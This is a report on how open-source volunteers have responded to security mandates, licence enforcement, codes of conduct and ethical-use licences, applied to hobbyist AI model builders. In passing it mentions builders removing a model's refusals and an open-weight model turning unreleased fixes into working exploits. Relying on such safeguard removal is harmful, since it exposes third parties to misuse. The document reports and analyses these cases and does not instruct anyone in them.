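The time required is enough to make the 40 casual builders leave, and crowding out makes 20 regular builders leave too. Devoted builders go from a fifth of the community to half. If casual builders publish one model a year, regular builders three and devoted builders fifteen, the number of new models per year falls only from 460 to 360, even though 60% of the people have left.

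A survey taken a year later would make the rule look more popular than it was, because most of the resentful builders would have left. Half of the original 100 resented the rule, but only 10 of the remaining 40 do. The example does not show whether the site became safer, since enjoyment may be unrelated to how careful someone is. It also leaves out builders who fill in the form without doing the work it requires, which is probably the easiest response.

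### From students to model builders

No experiment seems to have imposed a safety requirement on some hobbyist model builders and not others, so any prediction about them rests on analogy. The Zurich game is a poor guide to how control affects enjoyment, because agents were dividing money rather than doing something they loved. It shows how control affects generosity, so it is most relevant to builders who take precautions out of obligation or concern for others.

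A platform rule should also cause less offence than the minimum in the game did, since it usually applies to everyone. It may still cause some, because many developers in the Debian dispute cared about how the decision had been made even though it put no new duty on them. Debian's developers shared a project and could vote on how it was run. Most builders on Hugging Face work alone, so they may feel less envy when someone else gets paid, but they also have fewer ways to help shape a rule and come to see it as their own.

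Of the Zurich results, the harm done by a low minimum seems most likely to carry over to open-source AI, though later repetitions suggest the effect would be modest. A site that demands two sentences about risks may get two sentences from a builder who would otherwise have written a page. A high minimum worked in the laboratory because the software prevented agents from giving less and they could not leave. A platform can't similarly force builders to check their training images carefully, and builders who dislike the rule can publish elsewhere.

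For the same reason, a platform would probably gain more by making a precaution easier than by making it compulsory. In the invented example, a tool that cut the chore from three hours to one would keep all 40 casual builders if nobody resented the rule, and 80 of the 100 volunteers if half did.

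## How did open-source volunteers respond when asked to do more security work?

Software security is the closest precedent for asking unpaid model builders to take precautions. Most programs include packages written by strangers, so a flaw in one volunteer's code, or a stolen password to her account, can affect thousands of computers. For years, companies and foundations have asked developers to do more to protect the people who use their code, and few developers enjoy the work. The evidence is about software contributors, many of them paid, rather than people who build models.

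### How much time contributors give to security

In 2020 the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports Linux and many other open-source projects, and a Harvard research laboratory surveyed contributors to free and open-source software (FOSS). They emailed contributors to the most widely used projects and also opened the survey to any other contributor. The *Report on the 2020 FOSS Contributor Survey* (Nagle, Wheeler and colleagues, 2020) is based on answers from 1,196 people, about half of whom finished the questionnaire.

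On average, respondents spent 2.27% of their contribution time responding to security issues and wanted to raise that by only 0.06 percentage points. For someone who contributes ten hours a week, that is about 14 minutes on security and an increase of about 20 seconds. The translators of the report's Japanese edition noticed that its appendix gives 2.83% and 0.43 points instead, which is still very little. One respondent called security "a soul-withering chore" and another called it "an insufferably boring procedural hindrance", as quoted in Slashdot's *Open Source Developers Say Securing Their Code Is 'Insufferably Boring' and 'Soul-Withering'*.

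Respondents seem to have been indifferent to security work more than averse to it, since on average they wanted to spend less time on maintenance, bug reports and administration, but not on security. The question may also have missed some security work. It asked people to divide their time among eight tasks, so a developer who took care to make new code secure would probably have counted those hours as coding. Lack of training may also help explain the low figure, since 86.3% had formal training in software development but only 39.8% had any in writing secure software.

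Of the 577 people who answered the survey's question about pay, 51.65% received money for at least some of their open-source work, mostly from an employer, so the survey does not describe hobbyists alone. In *Company support for open source stable for 15 years now?!* (2020), open-source researcher Dirk Riehle wrote that he saw clear selection bias in the sample. But Nagle and colleagues found that both paid and unpaid contributors spent little time on security.

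When the researchers asked what outside help would be most useful, respondents were much keener for someone else to do security work than to learn to do it themselves. The most common choice was fixes for bugs and security flaws, at 65.7%, followed by code for new features and then money, at 36.4%. A third wanted free security audits, a quarter wanted an easier way to add security tools to the automated checks that run when code changes, and only 17.5% wanted a free course on writing secure software.

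### What newer surveys add

In mid-2024, Tidelift surveyed maintainers, the people with the final say over what goes into a project. Tidelift pays maintainers to meet its business customers' security standards. *The Unpaid Backbone of Open Source* (Gooding, 2024) reports that 60% of the 437 respondents were unpaid. *60% of OSS Maintainers Are Unpaid, 44% Report Burnout*, a forum post that gives the results second-hand, says paid maintainers spent 13% of their time on security and unpaid ones 10%. These figures are much higher than those from 2020, but maintainers deal with more security problems than occasional contributors do, so the figures don't show that volunteers changed their habits.

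DEVOPSdigest's *It's Not Enough to Just Hope for Secure Open Source Software* describes a survey in which 78% of unpaid hobbyists spent ten hours a week or less on maintenance. For them, even 10% of that time would be at most an hour a week.

Paid maintainers reported better security practices than unpaid ones. *Survey finds compensation drives better open source software security behavior* reports that 53% of paid maintainers had several people review each change, compared with 27% of unpaid maintainers, and that 50% had a defined process for managing the packages they rely on, compared with 33%. These figures don't establish the title's claim that pay drives better behavior. Companies may prefer to pay people whose projects are already well run, and a volunteer working alone has nobody to review her changes. Tidelift also had a commercial interest in showing that payment works. Still, 44%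 of respondents were unpaid and would have liked some money, while 16% did not want any.

Maintainers and core contributors surveyed for the Linux Foundation's *Maintainer Perspectives on Open Source Software Security* (2023) favored the same kind of help as respondents to the 2020 survey. Their most popular choice for improving security was more intelligent security tools, followed by automation to reduce developers' fatigue. More recent figures on volunteers are scarce. For example, *The 2026 State of Open Source Report* (Open Source Initiative, 2026) covers more than 700 people who use open-source software at work, rather than the people who maintain it.

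### How two-factor login became compulsory

Two-factor login provides the best evidence of how developers respond when a platform requires extra security. Users must provide a second proof of identity besides a password, such as a code from a phone app or a physical security key, so someone who steals a maintainer's password still cannot upload a malicious version of her package.

In 2019 the security firm Trail of Bits and two partners added two-factor login to PyPI, the main site for sharing Python packages, so the volunteers who maintain packages did not have to build it. Trail of Bits' *Internet freedom with the Open Technology Fund* (2024) describes the work, which was done through the fund, a supporter of internet freedom projects. Few people used two-factor login at first. *PyPI security work*, a progress report on the project's forum, shows the share of logins with a second factor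 rising from 2.25% in May to 11.61% in August. By July 2022, 28,336 users had turned it on, according to Slashdot. For comparison, PyPI had about 750,000 project maintainers two years later.

GitHub's *Software security starts with the developer* (2022) reported in May 2022 that only about 16.5% of active users on GitHub, where most open-source developers keep their code, had two-factor login, as did 6.44% of users of npm, the JavaScript package site that GitHub owns. It announced that everyone who contributed code on GitHub.com would need a second factor by the end of 2023. GitHub had begun with npm, where attackers had taken over packages in 2021. In February 2022 it automatically enrolled the maintainers of the 100 most popular packages in two-factor login, according to Analytics Insight. It also added an extra login check for everyone who published on npm, which they did not have to set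 up.

PyPI also started with the packages that would do the most damage if an attacker took them over. In July 2022 it said that maintainers of "critical" projects, the top 1% by downloads over six months, would soon need two-factor login to publish. Vumetric's *PyPI mandates 2FA for critical projects, developer pushes back* (2022) reports that the rule covered 3,818 projects and 8,218 accounts.

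Google offered free security keys to make the demand easier to meet. PyPI's *Security key giveaway* lists 4,000 keys, two for each eligible maintainer so that losing one would not lock anyone out. That was enough for 2,000 people, about a quarter of the accounts. According to PortSwigger's *Google is providing Titan Security Keys to maintainers of projects*, the keys were available in only eleven countries, and maintainers elsewhere had to buy a key or use an app.

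In May 2023, PyPI extended the rule to everyone who maintained a project, with a deadline at the end of the year (PyPI, 2023). Donald Stufft, a PyPI administrator, explained that an attacker needs to compromise only one of the packages someone installs, however obscure. By then PyPI had a way to publish automatically that removed some of the extra steps, and it had money to hire a security engineer. Many maintainers would need a second factor anyway under GitHub's own rule.

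GitHub's *Securing millions of developers through 2FA* (2024) reports that, after the first year of the rollout, the "opt-in rate" was nearly 95% among contributors who had been told to enrol in two-factor login, although enrolment was mandatory for them. Adoption among all active contributors rose by 54%. If the starting point was still about 16.5%, that would bring the total to about 25%, because GitHub had not yet required most users to enrol. Requests for help with two-factor login fell by a third, although GitHub had expected them to rise. It credited the fall to a year of design work. GitHub gave no figure for people who stopped contributing because of the rule.

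Some developers also did more than the minimum. PyPI accepts codes from a phone app as a second factor, but a fake login page can steal them. By the end of 2025, more than 52% of active users had a second factor that resists this kind of phishing, according to PyPI (2025). Convenience probably explains part of the shift, because PyPI had added an email check for people using app codes.

### A maintainer deletes his package

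The 2022 rule for critical projects provoked the best-known protest. Markus Unterwaditzer maintained atomicwrites, a small package that the popular testing tool pytest relied on. He deleted it from PyPI and uploaded it again to reset its download count and so remove the "critical" label. This removed the old versions and broke other people's software. PyPI later restored the old versions, according to the programming podcast Talk Python.

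Unterwaditzer then declared the package obsolete. He wrote, "PyPI wants me to enable 2FA just because I maintain this package." Developers of the build tool Pantsbuild shared the message in their chat and had little sympathy. One said the damage would have been easier to understand if he had been protesting something serious, such as unpaid work.

Other developers objected without deleting anything. Armin Ronacher, who created the web framework Flask, accepted that the rule made sense for PyPI but said his first reaction to its email was not positive. He argued that a package becomes critical when other people adopt it, which its developer doesn't choose. Two-factor login was a mild demand, but he worried that PyPI could later add harsher ones for the same packages. In *A defunct project of mine has been categorized as "critical"*, a maintainer posting as skip said PyPI had congratulated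 him on a package he had told people to stop using, and asked how to get rid of the label.

PyPI acknowledged that some people chose to distribute their code elsewhere. But the number who left seems to have been small enough for the site to extend the rule to all maintainers ten months later. A phishing attack that summer also helped its case. In August, attackers tried to trick PyPI users into giving away their passwords, but accounts with hardware keys were safe, according to TechTarget's *PyPI phishing renews call for mandatory 2FA, package signing*.

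### How far optional measures spread

Developers can also choose from several voluntary security schemes. A project earns the Best Practices Badge, for example, by answering a checklist about how it handles security. The OpenSSF Scorecard, a program from the Linux Foundation's Open Source Security Foundation, automatically rates a project on practices such as whether someone reviews each change.

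| Precaution | Status | Share | Who was counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the badge scheme as a source of security advice, 2020 | Optional | 8.4% | Respondents to Nagle and colleagues |
| All of a contributor's projects require two-factor login to accept changes, 2020 | Optional | 20.3% | Respondents to Nagle and colleagues |
| All of a contributor's projects sign their releases digitally, 2020 | Optional | 22.5% | Respondents to Nagle and colleagues |
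| Having heard of frameworks such as Scorecard, 2024 | Optional | About 40% | Maintainers in Tidelift's survey |
| Two-factor login on GitHub, 2022 | Optional for most | 16.5% | Active users |
| Two-factor login on GitHub, 2023 to early 2024 | Required | Nearly 95% | Contributors told to enrol |

The rows measure different things, and knowing about Scorecard is much easier than acting on its results. But each optional measure reached fewer than half of the people counted, even in surveys that probably attracted unusually committed contributors.

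Nagle and colleagues asked people why their projects did not require two-factor login, and most said they had never made a decision about it. One answered that it "was the default". Others worried that an extra step would put off newcomers, or saw no need for it in a project with a handful of contributors. Requiring two-factor login by default would reach the first group without persuasion, but the others would need evidence that small projects are at risk.

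### Are volunteers suppliers?

Businesses often describe the open-source packages they use as part of their "software supply chain". In *I am not a supplier*, the developer Thomas Depierre rejected the comparison. He argued that a supplier has a paying customer and a contract that sets out what the customer will get, while a volunteer publishes code under a licence that offers it "as is", without warranty, and may not know who uses it. In his view, a company that wants guarantees should pay someone to provide them. Depierre did not oppose PyPI's rule, but in *What Security Tokens For 2FA Say About FOSS Consumers* (2023) he wrote that it had made him think about unfair burdens and double standards.

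Stufft replied to a version of this argument when he announced the wider rule. He said that individual developers install packages too, and are in a worse position than companies, which can hire people to check the code and clean up after an attack. PyPI's own volunteers also have to deal with stolen accounts. *Yes, I have opinions on your open source contributions*, a reply to Ronacher, points out that most developers are also users. OpenSSF supported the rule but accepted that maintainers might see such demands as requiring an unpaid guarantee they had never agreed to give.

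Depierre's argument is a weaker objection to a brief setup task, such as turning on two-factor authentication, than to regular audits or urgent fixes. Two-factor authentication takes little time once it is working, and it protects the platform that hosts the volunteer's code for free. An audit can take many evenings, and much of the benefit may go to companies that sell products containing the code.

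The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which became law in 2024, largely treats volunteers as Depierre wanted. It makes manufacturers responsible for the security of the digital products they sell in the EU, including the open-source components inside them. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component must report it to the component's maintainer and share any fix it develops. People who publish software without trying to make money from it have no duties under the Act, and neither do people who only contribute code to someone else's project. Accepting donations doesn't change this unless the aim is to make a profit.

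The Act has lighter rules for "open-source software stewards", which are foundations and other organisations that give long-term support to software meant for commercial use. Stewards must have a written security policy and cooperate with regulators, but they cannot be fined. Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting. Most of their other duties begin in December 2027, so it is too early to tell whether companies will send volunteers more fixes or just more questions.

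### AI changes the workload

AI has made it much easier to look for flaws, and to claim to have found one. At the end of January 2026, curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for security reports. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, had complained that people were sending in AI-generated reports of flaws that did not exist, and that checking them was exhausting his small security team. False reports were already a problem in the 2020 survey, where one maintainer complained that automated tools raised so many false alarms that they were very frustrating to use.

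Genuine reports can take even more time, because someone has to write, test and release a fix. They also become more urgent if attackers can use AI too. In Epoch AI's test on Firefox, an open-weight model turned fixes that were public but not yet released into working attacks, which suggests that maintainers will have less time to get a fix to users after writing it.

AI could reduce the work if it produced good fixes as well as reports, since most survey respondents in 2020 wanted fixes. A volunteer would still have to review them. There seems to be no survey on whether AI has so far saved unpaid maintainers more time than it has taken up.

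### Would the same approach work for AI models?

Two-factor login spread because platforms required it for publishing and other organisations paid much of the cost. Google supplied security keys, and Amazon Web Services helped fund PyPI's security work, according to PyPI's *Safety & Security Engineer* (2024). A platform that hosts AI models could similarly scan training images when someone uploads them, or test models with a standard set of harmful prompts on its own computers. This would be much less work for hobbyists than running the tests themselves.

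But a platform can easily check whether an account uses two-factor login, while it cannot check whether a builder has thought carefully about misuse. Two-factor login also leaves the software unchanged, whereas guardrails can make a model worse at what its users want, as they did for the novelist who removed a model's refusals to write her crime scenes.

Security flaws and model misuse also tend to harm different people. A security flaw usually harms a project's own users, who therefore have reason to press the maintainer for a fix. When someone uses an image model to make sexual pictures of a classmate, the victim is the classmate, who may never have heard of the model, and the user has no reason to complain. Stufft could tell developers that better security protected them as well, but few model builders would expect to be victims of their own models. User pressure helps keep software secure,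 but it may push model builders towards fewer safeguards.

The precedent applies best to attacks that harm the person who downloads a model. Some model file formats can carry hidden code that runs when someone opens the file, and an attacker with a builder's password could replace a popular model with a malicious one. Model builders have the same reasons as software maintainers to accept precautions against these attacks, including wanting to protect their own computers.

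## Which norms do open-source communities enforce, and which do they refuse?

PyPI could require two-factor login because it controlled who could upload packages. Open-source projects have enforced their own rules for decades, usually with weaker tools. Their members have sued companies for withholding source code and suspended prominent colleagues over their behaviour. But they have mostly rejected rules about how people may use the finished software, even when a fellow contributor proposed them. Almost all of the evidence again concerns software developers.

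### From criticism to court

The mildest sanction is public criticism. In *Guarding the Commons*, O'Mahony (2003) studied how six large projects, including Linux, Debian and Apache, protected their work. She interviewed 75 contributors, about two-thirds of whom had employers that let them work on open source. In all six projects, people who noticed someone breaking a licence or a community norm complained on mailing lists, where everyone could see the complaint and who had made it.

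Maintainers can also refuse to include a contribution in the official version. One of O'Mahony's interviewees described a contributor who had become possessive about his part of a program. A colleague told him "this isn't your code, this is our code" and threatened to replace his code with someone else's.

Loss of standing is more serious. A project can remove someone from its core team or withdraw their right to approve other people's changes, although they can still submit work like anyone else.

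Open-source communities can also enforce norms by excluding contributors. In 2021 the Linux maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman banned contributions from the entire University of Minnesota after researchers there had submitted deliberately flawed changes to see whether reviewers would catch them. Most people at the university had nothing to do with the study. The researchers apologised and withdrew their paper, and kernel developers spent weeks rechecking the university's earlier contributions.

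The last resort is legal action, which is slow and expensive, and usually open only to people who hold copyright in the code.

Several of these sanctions work only when people share a project. The railway-poster enthusiast works alone, so nobody can reject her adapter or remove her from a core team. Other builders can still criticize her, stop using her models or ban her from a forum.

### The freedom to leave

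Open-source licences guarantee that anyone who dislikes a project's decisions can fork it, which means copying the code and developing it separately. A developer excluded from a project therefore loses colleagues, the project's name and most of its users, but keeps the code.

The same freedom limits what a project's leaders can do. In 2003 the team behind XFree86, the software that drew windows on most Linux desktops, removed the developer Keith Packard from its core group. The next year it added an unpopular condition to its licence. The main Linux distributions switched to X.Org, a fork that Packard and other former contributors worked on, and XFree86 largely fell out of use.

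Gregorio Robles and Jesús González-Barahona examined 220 software forks in *A Comprehensive Study of Software Forks* (2012) and attributed about 7% to differences within the development team. More often, people forked a project because they wanted different features or because the original had stopped. The 7% figure probably understates how much forking affects governance, since leaders who fear a fork may back down before anyone starts one.

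Forking also makes it hard to withdraw code in protest. In September 2019 Seth Vargo learned that his former employer, the software company Chef, had a contract with US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). He deleted code he had written that Chef's customers relied on. Chef republished a copy within hours, as the licence allowed. But the protest drew wide attention, and the criticism had more effect than the deletion. Within days Chef said it would not renew the contract.

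Forking a model is even easier than forking software, because a copy of a model works indefinitely without maintenance, while a software fork needs people to keep fixing bugs. Anyone who objects to a builder's new guardrails can keep using the old version or upload it under another name.

### How volunteers enforce the GPL

Open-source developers have put the most effort into enforcing copyleft, the rule that modified versions, when distributed, must be shared on the same terms. Richard Stallman, who founded the free-software movement, wrote it into the GNU General Public License (GPL). He told O'Mahony that without it, a company could release an improved proprietary version of a free program, and people who expected this would be reluctant to contribute. O'Mahony cites a study of 25,792 SourceForge projects, 70% of which used the GPL.

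One of O'Mahony's interviewees estimated that 90% to 95% of users had no obligations under the GPL because they only ran the software. The obligations fall on those who modify or distribute it, who are often companies with a product to sell.

Many reports of violations came from customers who had bought a product, recognised the free software inside and failed to get its source code. One interviewee received two to five reports a week, of which about one a fortnight was valid. The copyright holder would write to the company privately, and a lawyer's letter might follow. Enforcers asked the company to publish the missing code or stop distributing the program, and sometimes to appoint a compliance officer they could call next time. Interviewees, who had an interest in describing their own methods as effective, said most companies made an honest effort to comply. At that point, no case was known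 to have reached court.

That changed in 2004, when Harald Welte, a developer of the Linux networking software Netfilter, won an injunction in Munich against the network equipment seller Sitecom. His project, gpl-violations.org, later pursued many other companies. In the United States, developers of BusyBox, a set of small tools found in many household devices, began suing manufacturers in 2007. FOSS Force's *Judge Signals Win for Software Freedom Conservancy in Vizio GPL Case* (2025) reports that these early suits ended with companies paying and promising to comply.

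A company can satisfy the GPL by publishing code that nobody else wants. Rob Landley, one of the BusyBox plaintiffs, later complained that the lawsuits had not added any useful code to the project, and he developed a replacement under a permissive licence.

In 2015 the Free Software Foundation and the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports open-source projects, published *The Principles of Community-Oriented GPL Enforcement*. Under these principles, enforcers should aim for compliance, treat a lawsuit as a last resort and never prioritize financial gain, though they may ask a violator to cover their costs.

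### The developer who sued for money

Patrick McHardy tested those principles. He had chaired Netfilter's core team and held copyright in some of its code. In Germany, he began pursuing companies whose products contained that code.

McHardy would find a violation and ask the company to sign a declaration that it would pay a penalty if it broke the licence again. A company that sells many devices will find it difficult to get every detail of GPL compliance right, so he could often find another violation and claim the penalty. Slashdot's *Linux Developer McHardy Drops GPLv2 'Shake Down' Case* relays claims by Geniatech, one of his targets, that he had brought more than 38 cases, demanded €1.8 million in one of them and received over €2 million altogether. Practical Technology's *Attempt to shake down Linux users for Netfilter code use resolved* reports that he threatened more than 50 companies.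 His settlements were private, so outsiders could not check the totals.

At least some of the violations were real. Welte attended a hearing in the Geniatech case and wrote in *Report from the Geniatech vs. McHardy GPL violation court hearing* (2018) that the company's European chief executive had admitted to past failures. In 2017, McHardy had bought a Geniatech product that apparently came with neither source code nor an offer to supply it. He won an injunction that September but dropped the case in 2018.

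His fellow developers still turned on him. Netfilter suspended him from its core team in 2016. According to a message in *GPL defense issues*, a Linux mailing list thread, the deciding factor was his refusal to explain himself to the team. The Conservancy also criticized him publicly in *The Importance of Following Community-Oriented Principles in GPL Enforcement Work*, after giving him, by its own account, almost three months to respond. In 2017 Kroah-Hartman accused him of enforcing his claims "in secret and for large sums of money".

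That year many kernel developers also signed a statement, binding only on those who signed, that gave first-time violators 30 days after a notice to fix the problem and keep their rights. Linux's license, GPLv2, ends a violator's rights immediately and provides no automatic way to regain them, which had given McHardy more leverage.

None of the milder sanctions clearly stopped McHardy. Public criticism works on people who care what their colleagues think, and he had stopped answering his colleagues. In 2020 three current and former members of the core team sued him. The maintainer Pablo Neira Ayuso announced in 2022 that their settlement requires a majority vote of active members before anyone can take enforcement action over Netfilter code. The settlement also covers McHardy's earlier claims, including the penalties companies had agreed to pay.

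The companies he pursued had broken the licence, but the community punished him rather than them. Developers wanted companies to share code and keep using Linux. One participant in *GPL defense issues* feared that enforcement in the style of patent trolls would be "a death sentence for Linux".

### Can a television buyer enforce the licence?

The Software Freedom Conservancy is now trying to establish that people who buy a device can enforce the GPL too. It bought a Vizio television in 2018 and asked for the source code of the free software inside. According to PPC Land, Vizio tried and failed six times to supply it. The Conservancy sued in California in 2021, seeking the code but no financial compensation.

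Because the Conservancy is suing as a customer, it has to show that the GPL is a contract that benefits anyone who receives the software. DLA Piper's *SFC v. Vizio survives motion for summary judgment on third-party beneficiary issue* (2024) explains that the court let that argument proceed in December 2023. Two years later, the judge indicated in a tentative ruling that Vizio owed the Conservancy the code, but in February 2026 she sent the case to trial, according to Baker Botts' *When Consumers Enforce Open Source* (2026). A jury would have to consider whether buyers have rights under the licence, and whether Vizio made a separate promise by offering the source code in a menu on the television. The trial had already been postponed from January because an older case took priority. In June, Torque News reported that it was listed for 10 to 19 August 2026.

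Vizio had meanwhile won a narrower point in December 2025, when the judge ruled that GPLv2 does not require a manufacturer to let customers reinstall modified software on the television and have the device keep working. The Conservancy called the ruling irrelevant, saying it had never claimed that the device must keep working.

Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, welcomed the ruling in a post titled *GPLv2 affirmation…* (2025). He said Vizio had been wrong to withhold the code but accused the Conservancy of stretching the licence against the wishes of Linux's copyright holders. Other developers disagreed, and one replied that Linux was only one of 26 copyleft projects on the televisions and that Vizio's code was still incomplete. Jonathan Corbet calls the question of installation an old debate in *GPLv2 and installation requirements* (2026). Nobody in the argument defended keeping the source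 code secret, but even a norm with this much support can take five years to enforce against one company.

### Rules about how contributors treat each other

Many projects also have a code of conduct, which typically bans harassment and personal insults and names people who will handle complaints. *Code of Conduct in Open Source Projects* (Tourani, Adams and Serebrenik, 2017) found that hundreds or thousands of projects had adopted each of the most popular codes. The developer Coraline Ada Ehmke wrote one of these, the Contributor Covenant, in 2014. Tens of thousands of projects have since adopted it, including Linux in 2018.

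Projects that depend on volunteers had a practical reason to act, since hostile behavior drove some contributors away. In GitHub's 2017 survey of about 5,500 open-source users and developers, 18% had personally experienced a negative interaction such as rudeness or name-calling, and half had seen one happen to someone else. Of those who had experienced or witnessed one, 21% said they had stopped contributing to a project because of it.

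*Code of Conduct Conversations in Open Source Software Projects on GitHub* (Li, Pandurangan and colleagues, 2021) examined a random sample of discussions that involved codes of conduct. Projects often added a code with little discussion, and members often had little say. Moderators later used the codes to warn or discipline people, and a controversial decision could bring many objections. A project that copies its code from a template in a few minutes may therefore not debate it seriously until someone breaks it.

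Some projects enforce their codes of conduct even against important members. In August 2024, Python's steering council suspended Tim Peters, who had worked on the language since its early years, for three months. That November, Linux's code of conduct committee had maintainers refuse Kent Overstreet's contributions for one release cycle, about two months, after he abused another developer on a mailing list. Overstreet led development of a file system in the kernel, so the penalty also delayed improvements for its users.

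These are well-known cases, and there seems to be no reliable figure for how often projects enforce their codes of conduct. Counts of how many projects have adopted one, like counts of model cards, measure formal compliance and don't show that contributors have become more polite.

Codes of conduct also protect contributors from outsiders. Miller, Cohen and colleagues (2022) examined 100 toxic GitHub discussions in *"Did You Miss My Comment or What?"* and found that entitled and demanding comments from users were among the most common kinds of toxicity. A hobbyist who publishes a popular model may well get similar messages, and a code gives her grounds to block the senders.

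### Freedom zero

Open-source communities are far less willing to police what people do with their software. The Free Software Foundation lists four freedoms that a program must give its users, and the first, called freedom zero, is the freedom to run the program for any purpose. The Open Source Definition similarly says that a licence must not discriminate against any person or group, or restrict anyone from using the program in a particular "field of endeavor", such as business or genetic research.

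Linux distributions and software foundations use these definitions, or similar rules, to decide what software to accept. In the early 2000s Douglas Crockford, who popularized the JSON data format, released software under a permissive licence with the added line "The Software shall be used for Good, not Evil." The Free Software Foundation classed the licence as non-free. Google's code-hosting site rejected a project that used the licence, and Debian replaced a component of the programming language PHP that included Crockford's code. In 2016 the Apache Software Foundation told its projects to stop including software under the licence.

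Crockford has said that lawyers at IBM asked him for an exemption from the clause, so he gave the company, its customers, partners and "minions" permission to use his program for evil. In 2022 the maintainers of his Java library dropped the clause and put the code in the public domain. There is no sign that the clause prevented any evil, but it made work for many people whose uses were harmless.

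In August 2018 Jamie Kyle, a contributor to the JavaScript tool Lerna, tried to protect immigrants by adding a more specific restriction to its licence. It barred a list of companies that worked with ICE, including Microsoft and Amazon. Other developers protested, and Lerna's lead maintainer restored the old licence barely a day later. He also removed Kyle from the project for breaking its code of conduct, which governs how contributors treat each other.

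Ehmke published the Hippocratic License in September 2019, while developers were arguing about Chef's contract with ICE. Its first version allowed free use except for activities that knowingly harm people in violation of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The Open Source Initiative quickly announced that software under the licence was not open source. Later versions were more detailed, and the third let developers choose which restrictions to include, such as one on fossil-fuel extraction. There seems to be no reliable count of the projects that use the licence, but none on the scale of Linux or Apache has adopted it.

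The Open Source Initiative kept the same principle in its Open Source AI Definition, released in 2024. According to *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026), the definition requires that people be able to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, study it, modify it and share it. A licence that bans harassment therefore fails to meet the definition, as RAILs do, however reasonable the ban. The right to modify a system includes changing its output, so the definition protects a hobbyist who removes a model's refusals.

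The organisation did compromise on training data, but it made no similar concession on use. Developers may keep their data private if they describe it in enough detail, which disappointed many people who see data as the equivalent of source code. Agreement on the principle is weaker among people who work on AI policy. Smith and colleagues held a workshop for people from universities, companies, government and non-profits, and the participants disagreed about whether openness should come with conditions.

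### The argument over use limits

Ehmke and other members of the ethical-source movement argue that developers should have a say in what their work is used for. The researcher David Gray Widder interviewed Ehmke for Stack Overflow's *Can you stop your open-source project from being used for evil?* She accepted that an ethical licence might lead fewer people to use a program, but said that developers should care about what the software does to people, and that adoption, especially by large technology companies, is the wrong measure of success.

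She also answers the objection that wrongdoers ignore licences. Anonymous users might, she argues, but companies have lawyers who read them closely. Widder compares ethical licences to computer security, where no measure stops every attack but many make attacks less likely or harder. IBM's request to Crockford supports the claim that companies take such terms seriously, but it also suggests that vague terms mainly burden companies cautious enough to ask.

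The Free Software Foundation opposes even a ban on using software for torture. It argues that the ban would be unenforceable and that accepting it would open the way to many others. One developer might forbid use in war, and another might forbid use in meat production. Software often combines hundreds of packages. If a program used 400 packages and one in twenty had its own ethical clause, users would have to satisfy 20 clauses. The foundation expects that people would turn to proprietary software instead.

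Licence incompatibility makes this worse. The GPL forbids anyone who passes on a program from adding further restrictions, so a developer cannot combine GPL code with code under the Hippocratic License and distribute the result. A universal standard licence would reduce the accumulation of restrictions, but it would still conflict with the GPL unless the copyright holders of existing GPL code agreed to change their terms. Getting that agreement is close to impossible for a project like Linux, which has thousands of contributors, some of whom have died.

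People also disagree about who should decide what counts as harm. Crockford's clause didn't name anyone to decide, and Kyle's list left the decision to one contributor. The Hippocratic License refers to an international declaration, which is better, but governments and courts have argued for decades about how to apply it. A volunteer who thought a company had broken the licence would still have to persuade a court, probably at her own expense.

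The argument that use limits can't be enforced is weaker than it looks. Companies also break the GPL without being caught, and the Conservancy has spent years trying to get source code from one manufacturer, yet the Free Software Foundation does not conclude that copyleft is pointless. Copyleft violations are easier to detect, however. A customer can ask for source code and see whether it arrives, while someone who uses a program to harass a former partner does so in private. Copyleft also binds only the small share of users who modify or distribute software, whereas a use limit applies to everyone who runs it.

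The worry about vague and conflicting clauses is stronger because such clauses burden honest users, even without bad actors. That burden grows as more developers write their own restrictions.

### Do communities protect their own members first?

These cases suggest that open-source communities enforce duties to contributors more readily than duties to outsiders. Ehmke's Contributor Covenant, a code of conduct for how contributors treat each other, spread to tens of thousands of projects, while her licence to protect people outside those projects met organised opposition. But the two texts differ in other ways, since a project can adopt the Contributor Covenant without changing its licence or asking anything of the companies that use its software.

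| Norm | Who benefits most directly | How visible breaches are | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be civil to other contributors | Contributors | High, on public lists | Warnings and suspensions, even for senior members |
| Do not send in deliberately flawed code | Reviewers and users | Low until someone discovers it | Ban on a whole university |
| Pass on source code | Contributors and anyone who receives the software | Fairly high, on request | Criticism, private negotiation, occasional lawsuits |
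| Do not enforce the licence for profit | Companies that use the software | Low, because settlements are private | Suspension, then a lawsuit against McHardy |
| Do not use the software to harm people | People who may never use it | Usually low | Communities reject the rule as a licence term |

McHardy's case is the clearest problem for the simple version of the hypothesis, since his colleagues protected outside companies from a contributor. The Vizio case complicates it too, because the Conservancy wants source code for people who buy televisions, most of whom will never write code. But developers had their own reasons in both cases. In McHardy's, they wanted companies to keep using Linux, and in Vizio's, copyleft turns some users into contributors. Communities seem to protect outsiders when the same breach also threatens the project.

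The commitment to freedom zero probably explains more of the pattern than visibility does. Chef's contract with ICE and the work of the companies on Kyle's list were both public, but Lerna's developers still rejected a restriction. Someone may care about victims of misuse and still believe that a licence is the wrong way to protect them.

Widder's interviews with developers of an open-source deepfake tool, which puts one person's face on another's body, give some support to that reading. The developers felt they couldn't forbid pornographic uses because their licence was permissive. But they refused to help people making sexual videos without consent, and banned them from the project's chat rooms and forums. Projects use the same sanction against abusive contributors, but these developers were using it to enforce a duty to people outside the project. In both cases, anyone banned can keep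 using the software.

This is one project, and its developers may also have wanted to protect its reputation. The other cases are famous disputes rather than a representative sample. Nobody seems to have compared how the same projects respond to equally serious breaches against insiders and against outsiders. A fair test would also need to include breaches that maintainers noticed and ignored, which are rarely recorded publicly.

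If the pattern holds for AI, builders will readily challenge someone who exaggerates a model's abilities, hides malicious code in a file or uses another person's work without credit, because these breaches hurt other builders and the people who download models. Members of r/LocalLLaMA already challenge performance claims. They are less likely to challenge a builder whose model helps someone harass a stranger.

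## How do hobbyist and ideological model builders reason about misuse?

Two interview studies look most closely at what unpaid builders think about the strangers their work might hurt. One covers people who develop or use an open-source deepfake tool, and the other covers people who make image models, mostly alongside a full-time job. Together they include only 30 people, all of whom were willing to discuss ethics with academics. There is even less evidence about people who publish models without guardrails, because few of them have explained their reasons in public.

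### A deepfake project that bans pornography from its forums

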